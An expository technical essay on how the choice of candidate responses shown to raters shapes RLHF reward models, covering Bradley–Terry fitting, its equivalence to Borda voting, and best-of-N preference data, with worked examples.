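# How the choice of candidate responses shown to raters shapes the learned reward model

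## How responses are chosen, compared and turned into a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Raters compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. A second model, the reward model, learns from their choices to give any prompt and response a single score, and further training then pushes the language model towards responses that score highly. Someone has to choose which responses the raters see. Some researchers think this choice affects only how precisely the reward model learns what raters want, while others think it changes what the reward model learns.

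### One prompt, two answers

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. Asked whether it knew who the South African president is, Flan-T5-XXL, an older and much smaller model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, added that political positions change, and suggested checking a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer.

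The preferred answer is correct and the other is out of date, but the preferred answer is also longer and more cautious. A single comparison cannot show which of these qualities led the rater to choose it. The choice of candidates also affected what the rater was comparing. If both answers had come from GPT-4, both would probably have named Ramaphosa, and the rater would have been choosing between two wordings of the same fact.

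Raters' picks are also noisy. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, showed participants a query with two responses and a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Three days later, ten participants judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons, where random picks would match about half the time. A method that learns from such data has to treat each pick as partly random.

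### From picks to scores

The usual way to do that is the Bradley–Terry model, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as the basis of the most common reward-model objective. Write x for the prompt, y and y′ for two responses, and r(x, y) for the score of y. The model assumes that

P(a rater prefers y to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ, the logistic function, turns any difference in score into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded picks most likely. For each comparison, with y⁺ the response the rater chose and y⁻ the one the rater passed over, it adds up the loss

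−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

A pair adds 0.13 to the total loss when the chosen response scores two points above the rejected one, and 2.13 when it scores two points below, so pairs that the current scores rank wrongly have the most influence on training. In practice, the scoring function is a pretrained language model. Engineers replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, then train the whole model on the comparisons.

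As Liu and colleagues point out, only differences in score affect the loss, so adding ten points to every response to a prompt would not change it. The formula also does not include the rater's identity. If 60% of the rater population prefers y to y′, that share is the win probability of y against y′, and the loss is the same whether everyone is mildly unsure or two camps disagree.

The scores then steer the language model, or policy, meaning the model seen as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The standard objective is to choose the policy π that maximises

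(average reward under π) − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is the model before this stage and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from it. The penalty is there because a policy free to chase reward would exploit every error in the reward model. The ideal solution has a simple form:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y)).

Each response's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by the exponential of β times its score. If one response scores 0.3 points higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of 1.35 when β is 1 and by a factor of 20 when β is 10. For this reason, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that errors that look minor in the reward model can become large in the policy.

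### What fixes the pool

The response pool is the set or distribution of candidate responses to a prompt from which the compared pairs are drawn. The comparison distribution is how often raters see each pair, regardless of which response they prefer. Several engineering decisions together determine both.

Generating candidate responses requires choosing the model or models that write them and the decoding settings. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. The temperature setting reshapes that distribution to control how strongly the draws concentrate on the most likely tokens, with higher temperatures giving more varied output. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, restricts the draw to the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p. For instance, when *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*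 (2026) tests its reward models, it draws eight responses per prompt at temperature 0.8 and p = 0.95, which excludes the least likely tokens that together hold roughly 5% of the probability at each step.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a practitioner's guide, recommends sampling four to eight responses per prompt, at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0 and from several models, because raters' preferences among similar responses give the reward model little information. Eight responses make 28 pairs. The guide prices each human comparison at two to five dollars, so few projects will pay for all 28, and its own figures work out to between one and ten pairs per prompt.

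A person or an algorithm chooses which responses to compare. The simplest method is to choose pairs at random. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) describes a more elaborate method, in which several language models answer each prompt and the current reward model estimates a lower and an upper value for each answer's score. A selection rule uses these estimates to choose two answers, an annotator compares them, and the reward model trains on the result before the next batch. Under a scheme like this, the distribution of comparisons depends on what the reward model has learned so far, and two projects with identical pools of responses can end up with quite different comparisons.

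Filtering can change the data again after rating. The Hitchhiker's Guide suggests using three annotators per pair and discarding pairs on which fewer than 70% agree. Two out of three is only 67%, so the rule keeps only unanimous pairs. This doesn't change the pool of candidate responses, but it removes most signs of disagreement from the training data.

The last decision is how often to replace the model that generates the candidates. As training changes the policy, its responses become less like those that raters compared at the start. Developers can keep using the old comparisons, or they can sample new candidates from the current model and pay for new ratings. These new comparisons are called on-policy data.

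### An election with four candidates

Producing one ranking from many raters with different preferences is a voting problem. Much of the argument about response pools uses the vocabulary of social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one. In this vocabulary, raters are the voters and responses are the alternatives, or candidates.

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
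|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C, D |
| 5 | A, C, B, D |
| 7 | B, D, C, A |
| 6 | C, B, D, A |

In two-way contests, candidate C beats A by 13 votes to 8, B by 11 to 10, and D by 14 to 7. A candidate who beats every other candidate in this way is a Condorcet winner. Some elections have none, because majority preferences can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

The Borda count uses margins instead. For each rival, a candidate gets one point for every voter who prefers that candidate to the rival. B gets 13 points against A, 10 against C and 21 against D, for a total of 44. C gets 38, A 24 and D 20, so B wins. For reward models, it is more convenient to express a response's Borda score as the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to a response drawn at random from the pool.

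No voter ranks D first, and every voter ranks D below B. Yet if D had not run, B would have 23 points and C would have 24, so C would win, even though no voter had changed their mind about B and C. B was ahead only because it gained more points from beating D than C did.

A fitted Bradley–Terry model does the same, because it ranks responses by their Borda scores if each response can take any score and comparisons are unlimited. If the four candidates are responses, the 21 voters are the rater population, and every pair is shown equally often, the best-fitting scores put B about 0.32 above C. That gap implies that 58% of raters prefer B to C, but the true figure is 48%. When the model is fitted again without D, C scores about 0.065 above B. If β is 10 and the original model produces B and C equally often, the trained policy would produce B about 25 times as often as C when D is included,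 and C about twice as often as B when D is left out.

No set of Bradley–Terry scores could have matched these voters exactly. C beat B 11–10, so C needs the higher score, but then C should also beat D by a larger margin than B does, and its margin was not larger. The model is therefore misspecified, meaning that no member of the Bradley–Terry family generated the data.

In voting theory, a group of candidates are clones if no voter ranks an outsider between any two of them. Nicolaus Tideman gave this definition in 1987, and *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (2025) restates it. A voting rule is independent of clones if adding or removing a clone leaves the result essentially unchanged. According to *Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026), instant-runoff voting and a rule called ranked pairs have this property, but most other well-studied rules for ranked ballots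 lack it. Clones under Tideman's definition need not be similar. In the election above, B, C and D are clones because every voter puts A either first or last, although the voters plainly do not think the three alike. Work on reward models needs a definition closer to the everyday sense. A near-duplicate, or approximate clone, is a response so close to another that every rater values the two almost equally, such as a second GPT-4 answer that names Ramaphosa in a different word order.

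Dai and Fleisig (2024) describe the limits of the comparison with elections in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*. An election has a fixed list of candidates, and theorists often assume that every voter ranks all of them. In RLHF the possible responses are endless, raters see only a sample, and each rater compares only a few. The output also differs, because a reward model has to score responses that nobody has compared. The important difference for response pools is that an election's list of candidates is public and settled before anyone votes, whereas in RLHF the sampling settings determine the list.

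### Two conditions with one name

Two different principles go by the name "independence of irrelevant alternatives", and mixing them up makes the debate very hard to follow.

One condition comes from the psychologist Duncan Luce and concerns the choice probabilities of a single chooser. In *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2020) state it as a requirement that the odds of choosing a over b be the same whatever else is on the menu. Luce proved that a chooser who has some chance of picking either option in any pair meets this condition exactly when each option has a fixed score α and the chooser picks option a from a menu with probability e^α(a) divided by the sum of e^α over the menu. For a menu of two, this is the Bradley–Terry formula, so Luce's condition is built into the model.

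Luce's property is not always a sensible condition. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) imagine a system guessing a person's favourite pet, where half of all people prefer dogs and half prefer cats. People offered "dog" and "cat" choose "dog" half the time. If "feline" is added as a third option, a model with Luce's property and equal scores for all three predicts that people will choose "dog" only a third of the time, although no dog lover has any reason to switch. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this flaw does little harm in the ordinary procedure, where raters see only two responses at a time.

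The other principle comes from the economist Kenneth Arrow and concerns the collective ranking. It requires that if every voter's preference between x and y is the same in two sets of ballots, the collective ranking of x and y is also the same in both (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Arrow's Theorem*, 2014). The Borda count violates this principle. In the entry's example, three voters rank four candidates, and B beats A by 11 points to 10. The first voter, who prefers A to B, then moves B from second place to last. No voter's preference between A and B has changed, but B drops to 9 points and A wins.

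Arrow's condition, strictly, keeps the candidates fixed and varies the ballots, whereas removing D from the 21-voter election keeps the ballots fixed and varies the candidates. But Arrow illustrated his condition with a candidate who dies after polling, and scholars have argued ever since about whether the example fits. The version that varies the candidates is the useful one for reward models. It requires that the collective ranking of two responses not depend on which other responses are in the pool. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the name of Arrow's condition in this sense. In its simulation of RLHF with two options, the trained policy favoured B, the majority's choice, and almost never produced R. When a third option was added, the trained policy put nearly all its probability on R.

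A Bradley–Terry model can satisfy Luce's condition and still violate Arrow's. Luce's condition applies within one set of fitted scores, where the odds between B and C depend only on their two scores. Arrow's condition compares the rankings learned from different pools of responses, and refitting the model on a new pool can change both scores enough to reverse the order of B and C. This can happen even when raters see only B and C and so cannot be influenced by D. Comparisons involving D can still change the scores of B and C because the model is fitted to all the comparisons together, with a single score per response.

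### The question and the answers on offer

With few comparisons, any change of pool will shift the scores somewhat through chance alone. The harder question is whether a different pool would yield a different ranking of the same responses even with unlimited comparisons.

One view is that comparisons measure a reward that exists independently of the pool of candidate responses, so a better pool makes the measurement more precise but does not change what is measured. The statistical work that *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) reviews supports this view for data that follow a Bradley–Terry model. A rival view, which Halpern and colleagues set out, treats reward learning as a Borda vote among the responses shown, so the pool affects which response wins. Other researchers are more concerned with what the pool leaves out, since raters cannot reveal a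 preference between kinds of response they never see. Others argue on practical grounds that comparisons should use the current model's responses, because those are the ones the reward model will have to score. The most radical proposal is to replace the aggregation rule with one whose result depends less on the pool.

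## The view that the pool changes precision, not the target

There is a strong statistical argument that the pool cannot change the reward. If a single Bradley–Terry model generates every label, the true scores minimize the expected loss no matter which pairs the raters see.

### Why the choice of pairs cancels out

Take one pair of responses. Suppose a share p of raters prefers the first, and the reward model predicts a share s. The expected loss on this pair is

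−p log s − (1 − p) log(1 − s),

which is smallest when s equals p. Any other prediction adds an extra cost, and that cost is the KL divergence between the true and predicted shares. As *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* proves, the expected loss over a whole dataset is therefore a constant plus a multiple of

Σ (how often raters see the pair) × KL(true share ‖ predicted share),

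with one term for each pair.

Suppose that true scores r* generated the labels. Setting r = r* then makes every KL term zero, so their weighted sum is zero however often each pair is compared. No other scores can do better, because a KL divergence is never negative. Other scores can tie with r* only if they have the same gap between every two responses that were compared. If a chain of comparisons connects all the responses, those gaps determine every score, up to a constant added to all of them.

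Extra candidates do no harm in this setting. Suppose the true scores are 1 for B, 1.2 for C and 0 for D. Raters then prefer C to B 55% of the time, B to D 73% of the time and C to D 77% of the time. The direct comparison of B and C and the comparisons with D both imply that C leads B by 0.2. Including D or twenty near-duplicates of it in the pool only adds evidence for the same gap. D could change the winner in the 21-voter election because the voters' margins were not consistent in this way.

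Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove a much more general result. Covariate shift means that training and test inputs come from different distributions, while the relation between input and label stays the same. For a reward model, the input is a prompt with two responses and the label is the rater's choice. It might seem necessary to reweight the training pairs so that they resemble the test pairs. But if the model is well specified rather than misspecified, Ge and colleagues show that no algorithm beats plain maximum likelihood on the unweighted data by more than a constant factor. With n examples, its excess loss on the test distribution is at most of the order of

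Tr(I_T · I_S⁻¹) / n,

where the matrices I_S and I_T measure how much a training example and a test example reveal about the model's parameters. The pool affects I_S, and so the number of labels needed, but the error still goes to zero as n grows.

They also argue that modern models are expressive enough to make the assumption approximately true. However, I_S must still have an inverse, and expressiveness helps a reward model less than this argument suggests. A larger network can give any response any score, but only one score per response, so it could not have matched the 21 voters either.

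### What a bad pool costs

If raters compare GPT-4's answers only with each other, and Flan-T5's answers only with each other, their choices cannot place the two groups on one scale. Adding five points to the score of every GPT-4 answer would leave the loss unchanged. A neural reward model will still score both groups, but any gap between them will come from how the network generalises, not from the raters' choices.

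Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, show how the error depends on the comparison graph, which has a point for each item and a line for each compared pair. With d items and n comparisons spread evenly over the lines, the best achievable squared error, summed over the items, scales as d²/n. Comparing every pair achieves this rate, and so does a star, in which one item is compared with all the others. A path, in which each item is compared only with its neighbours, has a larger error, somewhere between d³/n and d⁴/n, because placing its two ends relative to each other requires adding up d − 1 noisy gaps.

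Two groups of responses, with every pair compared within each group but only one pair compared across them, are about as bad for precision as a path. If raters make 10,000 comparisons but only 25 are of the joining pair, the observed win share for that pair has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. A true 55% could easily come out as 45%, and the same error would affect every estimated score gap between the groups.

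Researchers who accept the single-reward assumption can treat the choice of pairs as a way to save labels. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* directs labels to pairs whose winner is still in doubt. If the plausible values for the reward gap between two responses run from 1 to 5, the winner is already clear. A range from −0.2 to 0.3 is much narrower but needs more labels, because either response could still win.

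*PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) instead collects labels that target the errors most harmful to the trained policy. Some pairs come from the current model. In others, one response comes from a version of the model tilted towards responses with high estimated reward and the other from a version tilted away from them. This cut labelling and computing costs by over 40% in one form of direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. But the labels came from an existing reward model rather than human raters, so the assumption that a single score lies behind every label was true by design, and the experiment could not test it.

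### Pairs made by picking the best of N

So far a label has meant that a rater compared the two responses in the pair, but developers often build pairs from a larger set of candidates. They draw N candidates from a base distribution, usually a language model's responses to the prompt, and a judge picks the best as the chosen response. The rejected response is a random one of the other N − 1 in a best-vs-random pair, and the one the judge ranks last in a best-vs-worst pair. With N = 2, both methods reduce to an ordinary comparison. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) recommends a hybrid, with the best of all the samples as the chosen response and the worst of only five as the rejected one.

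Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, study what reward a model learns from such pairs. They assume that each response has one hidden quality score, without ties, and that the judge always picks the response with the highest score. The chosen response in a pair is then always the better one, so a reward model with no limit on its scores can keep lowering its loss by widening the gap between chosen and rejected responses' scores, and no finite set of scores minimizes the loss.

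They therefore begin with a simpler case, in which the rejected response is a fresh, independent draw from the base distribution. The fresh draw is sometimes better than the "chosen" response, and these apparent mistakes keep the gaps finite. Write P(y) for the base probability of y and P_N(y) for the probability that y is the best of N draws. The data contain y chosen over y′ in proportion to P_N(y)·P(y′), and y′ chosen over y in proportion to P_N(y′)·P(y). The Bradley–Terry model sets the score gap equal to the log of the ratio between these two quantities, so

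r(y) − r(y′) = log[P_N(y)/P(y)] − log[P_N(y′)/P(y′)].

The learned reward is therefore log[P_N(y)/P(y)] plus a constant. It measures how much more common a response becomes when the judge keeps only the best of N.

To see that this reward keeps the judge's ranking, let F(y) be the share of the base distribution that is no better than y, and F⁻(y) the share that is strictly worse. Response y is the best of N if all N draws are no better than y but not all of them are strictly worse, so P_N(y) = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N. Dividing by P(y), which equals F(y) − F⁻(y), gives

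P_N(y)/P(y) = F(y)^(N−1) + F(y)^(N−2)·F⁻(y) + … + F⁻(y)^(N−1).

F and F⁻ are both higher for better responses, so the sum is too. The order is therefore correct for every N and every base distribution that gives the responses nonzero probability.

The same is not true of the gaps. The table shows the formula applied to four responses called poor, fair, good and best. In the last column, good responses make up 70% of the pool and the others 10% each.

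| Gap in learned reward | Equal shares, N = 2 | Equal shares, N = 8 | 70% good, N = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor to fair | 1.10 | 5.54 | 1.10 |
| Fair to good | 0.51 | 3.21 | 1.30 |
| Good to best | 0.34 | 2.24 | 0.55 |

The judge's opinion of the four responses is the same in every column, but changing N or the pool changes the labels, because "chosen" means that a response beat N − 1 others. This is consistent with the earlier argument, which held the win probabilities fixed and varied only how often raters saw each pair.

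For the pairs that developers use in practice, Pukdee and colleagues prove an approximate version. If the reward model's scores are bounded, the reward learned from best-vs-random pairs approaches the one learned with an independent rejected response as N grows. The reward learned from best-vs-worst pairs approaches a similar target faster. That target is log[P_N(y)/W_N(y)], where W_N(y) is the probability that y is the worst of N. The two results fit together a little awkwardly, because the reward gaps in the formulas keep growing with N, and a model with bounded scores eventually cannot reproduce them.

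### Wider margins, fewer kinds of comparison

The margin of a pair is the gap between its two target rewards. When the rejected response is independent, the margin grows roughly as N·log[F(y)/F(y′)]. A wide margin helps when labels are few, because a moderate estimation error will not reverse the order of the two rewards.

The pool affects margins through what Pukdee and colleagues call between mass, the share of the base distribution that lies between two responses in quality. In the table, raising the share of good responses from 25% to 70% widens the gap between fair and best from 0.85 to 1.85. Between mass is only a rough guide, however, because the formula uses a ratio, so the same between mass adds much more to the margin near the bottom of the pool. Moving from the 10th to the 20th percentile adds about 0.69 for each extra candidate, while going from the 90th to the 100th adds about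 0.11.

A large N also makes the data less informative about how the weaker responses compare. In the equal-shares example with N = 8, the best response wins 90% of the candidate sets and the fair one only about 0.4%. The data therefore rarely show the fair response beating the poor one, because both usually lose to something better.

Connectivity measures this loss. Any two reward functions that the model could learn have an average squared disagreement about reward gaps on the training pairs, and another on the test pairs. Connectivity is the lowest possible ratio of the first to the second. When it is close to zero, two reward models can agree on nearly all the training data and still rank the test pairs differently.

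Pukdee and colleagues describe connectivity as exponentially small in N, but their bounds do not quite prove this. The lower bound shrinks exponentially, but the upper bound includes a term that does not shrink with N. With an independent rejected response, the comparisons end up forming a star around the best response. Shah and colleagues found that an evenly weighted star is among the best designs when the true scores stay within fixed limits. Large N breaks that condition because the target gaps keep growing.

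Real data provide some evidence that connectivity matters. For *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, the same three researchers trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four preference datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions. Training on SHP, which had the highest connectivity to the test pairs, gave 78.4% accuracy, compared with 74.0% for HH-RLHF and 74.8% for PKU-SafeRLHF. UltraFeedback's own training pairs did best, at 82.2%, with lower connectivity than SHP but wider margins. Accuracy followed connectivity only loosely, as PKU-SafeRLHF had about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity and did no worse. The datasets also differ in many other ways.

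The practical advice is to use a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when they are plentiful, but this depends on how much work each label takes. Finding the best of N candidates in a knockout tournament takes N − 1 pairwise comparisons, or 15 for 16 candidates. Pukdee and colleagues give an upper limit of log₂ N comparisons, rounded up, which is 4 for 16 candidates, but that is the number of rounds in the tournament.

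### What the experiments found

In the synthetic test, one small neural network defined the true rewards of 16 items, and another of the same design learned them. The rejected response was an independent draw, and the test covered all pairs evenly. With few triplets (each a prompt with a chosen and a rejected response), larger values of N gave higher accuracy. From 8,192 triplets onwards, N = 2 did at least as well as larger values, and at 131,072 it beat N = 8 by up to 10 percentage points.

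For a more realistic test, Pukdee and colleagues generated responses to UltraFeedback prompts with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used an existing reward model as the judge. With best-vs-random pairs, 2,048 triplets at N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 triplets at N = 2. The smaller dataset required 32,768 generated responses, twice as many as the larger one. If people had picked each best response by knockout, the smaller dataset would also have required 30,720 judgements, compared with 8,192 for the larger one. A large N therefore saves human effort only if picking the best of 16 responses takes a person much less effort than making 15 separate comparisons.

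Small N never overtook large N on UltraFeedback, even with the most data. The researchers suggest that connectivity matters less there because the test pairs do not cover all possible responses evenly. That may be right, but the reversal has still been shown only on synthetic data.

They then changed the pool, using best-vs-random pairs with N = 4 and 512 triplets per dataset. Before drawing candidates, they made responses in one band of the judge's scores more or less common. On PKU-SafeRLHF, where the task is to tell harmful responses from acceptable ones, adding responses from around the 15th percentile gave the clearest improvement in accuracy, while adding them from around the 85th lowered it substantially. This is what between mass predicts, since a safety pool needs plenty of mediocre responses between the harmful and the acceptable.

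The mathematics result is harder to interpret. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, the theory predicts that a pool rich in nearly correct solutions should work best, but adding high-scoring responses lowered accuracy, and thinning out the middle-scoring ones raised it. The researchers note that the original pool was already strong. Its scores were around 25, about the same as the chosen responses in the test set, while the rejected ones averaged 15. This explains the result, but the percentile band that helps evidently depends on how strong the pool is to begin with. The judge also sometimes scored wrong answers above right ones, so the researchers kept only test pairs in which the right answer led by at least two points.

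For general prompts from UltraFeedback, adding middle- and high-scoring responses lowered accuracy, and removing some of them raised it. The researchers take this as support for spreading the pool over a broad range of quality, although they call the evidence from the score distributions weaker. All three results concern how well a reward model learns from limited data (512 triplets), so they cannot distinguish a change in precision from a change in the target.

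### One reward behind every label

Accuracy in these experiments depends only on the order of the scores, but policy training also uses the sizes of the gaps between them. Suppose the reward is log[P_N(y)/P(y)], the starting policy is the base distribution and β is 1. The ideal policy then gives each response a probability proportional to P(y) · P_N(y)/P(y), which equals P_N(y). With four equally likely responses, the policy produces the best one 44% of the time if N is 2 and 90% of the time if N is 8. A developer could partly compensate by lowering β, but N also changes the relative sizes of the gaps. So the way the pairs are made affects what the language model does, even with a perfect judge and a correct ranking.

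The correct ranking depends in turn on the premise that one hidden score underlies every label. For ordinary comparisons, *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives an exact test of whether one set of scores can fit. The test adds up the log odds of the comparisons around a loop, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Bradley–Terry scores can match the raters' choices only if every loop adds up to zero. A population with mixed preferences can fail this test, but so can a single rater whose attention is uneven.

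Suppose A is better than B, and B is better than C, but C's flaw is obvious next to B and easy to miss next to A. The rater picks A over B 52.5% of the time, A over C 55% and B over C 73%. The rater picks the better response more often than not in every pair, but the log odds around the loop sum to 0.1 + 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.9, and a Bradley-Terry model requires them to sum to zero. If the rater sees all three pairs equally often, the fitted model ranks B first, because B wins 60% of its comparisons and A only 54%. If the rater never sees B with C, the model ranks A first. The comparisons connect all three responses in both cases, and more labels would not make the two rankings agree.

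When the premise fails, no scores can make all the KL terms zero, and the frequencies determine which pairs the model fits well and which it fits poorly. Extra data can then help little. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* reports a simulation in which going from 128 comparisons to 131,072 reduced the average error in predicted win probabilities from 10.2 percentage points to 6.6 when no Bradley–Terry scores fitted the choices. When such scores did fit, the error fell from 6.9 points to 2.8. The guarantee from Ge and colleagues also no longer holds when the model is misspecified, and reweighting the training data towards the test distribution can then work better.

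Xing found that real votes fail the loop test. In Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of two language models, the loops were too large to be explained by sampling noise. But those votes rank whole models, so they don't show how often the premise fails among responses to a single prompt.

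## The view that reward learning is a Borda vote among the responses shown

In the 21-voter election, the fitted Bradley–Terry model ranked the candidates by their Borda scores. The view that reward learning is a Borda vote rests on a theorem that extends this result to any pool of responses. The theorem holds if the model can give each response any score, comparisons are unlimited, and the two responses in each pair are drawn independently from the pool.

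### Three responses and four groups of raters

Suppose raters rank three responses to a prompt as follows.

| Share of raters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 5% | A, B, C |
| 40% | A, C, B |
| 35% | B, A, C |
| 20% | B, C, A |

B beats A by 55% to 45% and C by 60% to 40%, so B is the Condorcet winner. A beats C by 80% to 20%.

If the pool contains only A and B, the fitted model gives B a reward 0.20 higher than A's, which is the log of 55/45. If C is added and each response has an equal share of the pool, A gets the highest reward, even though nobody ranks C first. The fitted rewards are about 0.92 for A, 0.78 for B and 0 for C. The model now predicts that 53.5% of raters prefer A to B, when only 45% do.

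If β is 10 and the original model produces A and B equally often, the trained policy produces B about seven times as often as A when C is absent, and A about four times as often as B when C is present.

### Why the fitted scores follow the Borda scores

For a fixed prompt, write q(y) for the share of response y in the pool and P(y ≻ z) for the win probability of y against z. The Borda score is

Borda(y) = Σ_z q(z) · P(y ≻ z),

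where a response drawn against itself counts as half a win. (Raters never judge such pairs, and leaving them out does not affect the fitted scores.) The expected loss is

L(r) = −Σ_y Σ_z q(y) · q(z) · P(y ≻ z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z)).

The proof, which Halpern and colleagues give in this form, has two steps. The first looks at how the loss changes when one score moves. The derivative of log σ(t) is 1 − σ(t), so the slope of the loss with respect to r(y) works out to

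q(y) · Σ_z q(z) · [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z)].

At the minimum, this slope is zero for every response. Dividing by q(y) and rearranging gives the first-order condition

Σ_z q(z) · σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Borda(y).

The left side is the model's predicted win rate for y against an opponent drawn from the pool, and the right side is y's actual win rate. The fitted model therefore matches every response's average win rate exactly, even where it gets particular pairs wrong. With equal shares of A, B and C, it overstates A's chances against B by 8.5 percentage points and understates A's chances against C by the same amount.

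For the second step, let f(t) = Σ_z q(z) · σ(t − r(z)), the predicted win rate of a response with score t. All responses are compared against the same pool, so the same f applies to each, and the first-order condition becomes f(r(y)) = Borda(y). Since σ is strictly increasing, f is too, so one response has a higher fitted reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score. In the example, the Borda scores are 58.3% for A, 55.0% for B and 36.7% for C.

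The proof works only if the loss has a minimum at finite scores. The loss has no such minimum if some group of responses wins every comparison with the rest, as happens with the judge who always picks the better response.

The gap between two Borda scores is a sum over opponents:

Borda(A) − Borda(B) = Σ_z q(z) · [P(A ≻ z) − P(B ≻ z)].

The bracket is −0.05 when the opponent is A or B, and +0.20 when it is C. If C's share of the pool is c, A's lead is therefore 0.25c − 0.05. A leads exactly when C makes up more than 20% of the pool, however A and B divide the rest.

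No choice of pool can rank B above A if A does at least as well as B against every opponent, because A's Borda score is then at least as high in every pool. This holds when one Bradley–Terry model generates all the labels and A has the higher true score, since A then has the better chance against any opponent. The statistical and voting arguments therefore agree in that case. It also holds when every rater prefers A to B and each rater's preferences are consistent. A reversal is possible only if A does better than B against some opponents and worse against others.

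All this assumes that the model trains on raters' individual votes. Some developers first replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues explain that training then amounts to the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat by majority vote. B beats both of the others, so it would come first with or without C. The pool could still matter under this rule if majorities formed a cycle.

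### From chess tournaments to reward models

The Bradley–Terry model predates its name. Zermelo (1929), in *Die Berechnung der Turnier-Ergebnisse als ein Maximumproblem der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung*, used it to rate chess players from tournament results. Zermelo gave each player a strength u and assumed that player i beats player j with probability u_i/(u_i + u_j), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with log u as the score.

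Zermelo was mainly interested in tournaments where some players meet more often than others. But his paper also proves that when every pair of players meets equally often, the fitted strengths rank the players by their total scores, as Glickman explains in *Introductory note to 1928*. If the games are replaced with voters' choices between two candidates, a candidate's total score is their Borda count.

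Lester Ford proved the same result in 1957, apparently without knowing of Zermelo's paper. In 1963, Hans Bühlmann and Peter Huber showed that among models in which the chance of winning depends on a difference in scores, only Zermelo's always ranks players by their total wins. The Borda result therefore depends on the logistic function. In the proof, the slope of the loss contains the unweighted difference between predicted and actual win probabilities, and another function would give each pair's difference its own weight.

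Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues (2009), in *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking*, connected this work to voting, and Halpern and colleagues credit them with the statement closest to the modern theorem. Camps, Mora and Saumell (2010) show that Zermelo's method can favor another option over the majority's first choice. In their example, 18 committee members rank four ways to spend a budget. More than half put the same item first, but the method gives that item 30% of the budget and another item 39%. They correct this by adjusting the table of pairwise results before fitting the strengths.

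Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, applied the theorem to hidden context in RLHF. Hidden context is their term for anything that influences a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity or instructions. For example, HH-RLHF combines comparisons in which raters looked for helpful answers with comparisons in which they looked for harmless ones. A reward model trained on both parts without labels distinguishing them combines the two criteria by Borda count, even if all the raters agree with one another.

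Their version assumes that every pair is equally likely and adds a small penalty on the squares of the scores, which guarantees a minimum even if one response always wins. The penalty doesn't change the Borda order in that setting. In an uneven pool it could, because it would have a larger effect on the scores of rare responses, which have few comparisons to offset it. Weighting the penalty by each response's share of the pool would prevent this.

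### How small a change can reverse the order

C needed a fifth of the pool to overturn B's lead. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) construct a case in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* where a much smaller share is enough. In their case, two types of rater are equally common, and each type chooses according to a Bradley–Terry model with its own rewards.

| Response | Reward for type 1 | Reward for type 2 | Average |
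|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| y₂ | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| y₃ | 4 | 4 | 4 |

When y₁ and y₂ are equally common, raising the share of y₃ from 0.02 to 0.04 makes the learned reward rank y₁ above y₂ instead of below it. Shirali and colleagues stress that this happens even with infinite data and when every response appears in the comparisons.

The arithmetic is the same as before. In a direct contest, y₂ wins 50.2% of the time, so its lead is tiny. Against y₃, though, y₁ wins 57.5% of the time and y₂ only 52.0%. In general, if one response's direct win probability exceeds one half by d, and the other does better against a third response by m, the order reverses once the third response's share of the pool passes

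d / (d + m).

For A, B and C, d is 0.05 and m is 0.20, which gives 20%. Here d is about 0.002 and m about 0.055, which gives 3.7%. Small changes can therefore cause a reversal only when the direct contest is nearly tied. But responses that nearly tie in votes can still differ in what raters care about. The average rewards of y₁ and y₂ differ by half a point, as much as those of y₁ and y₃.

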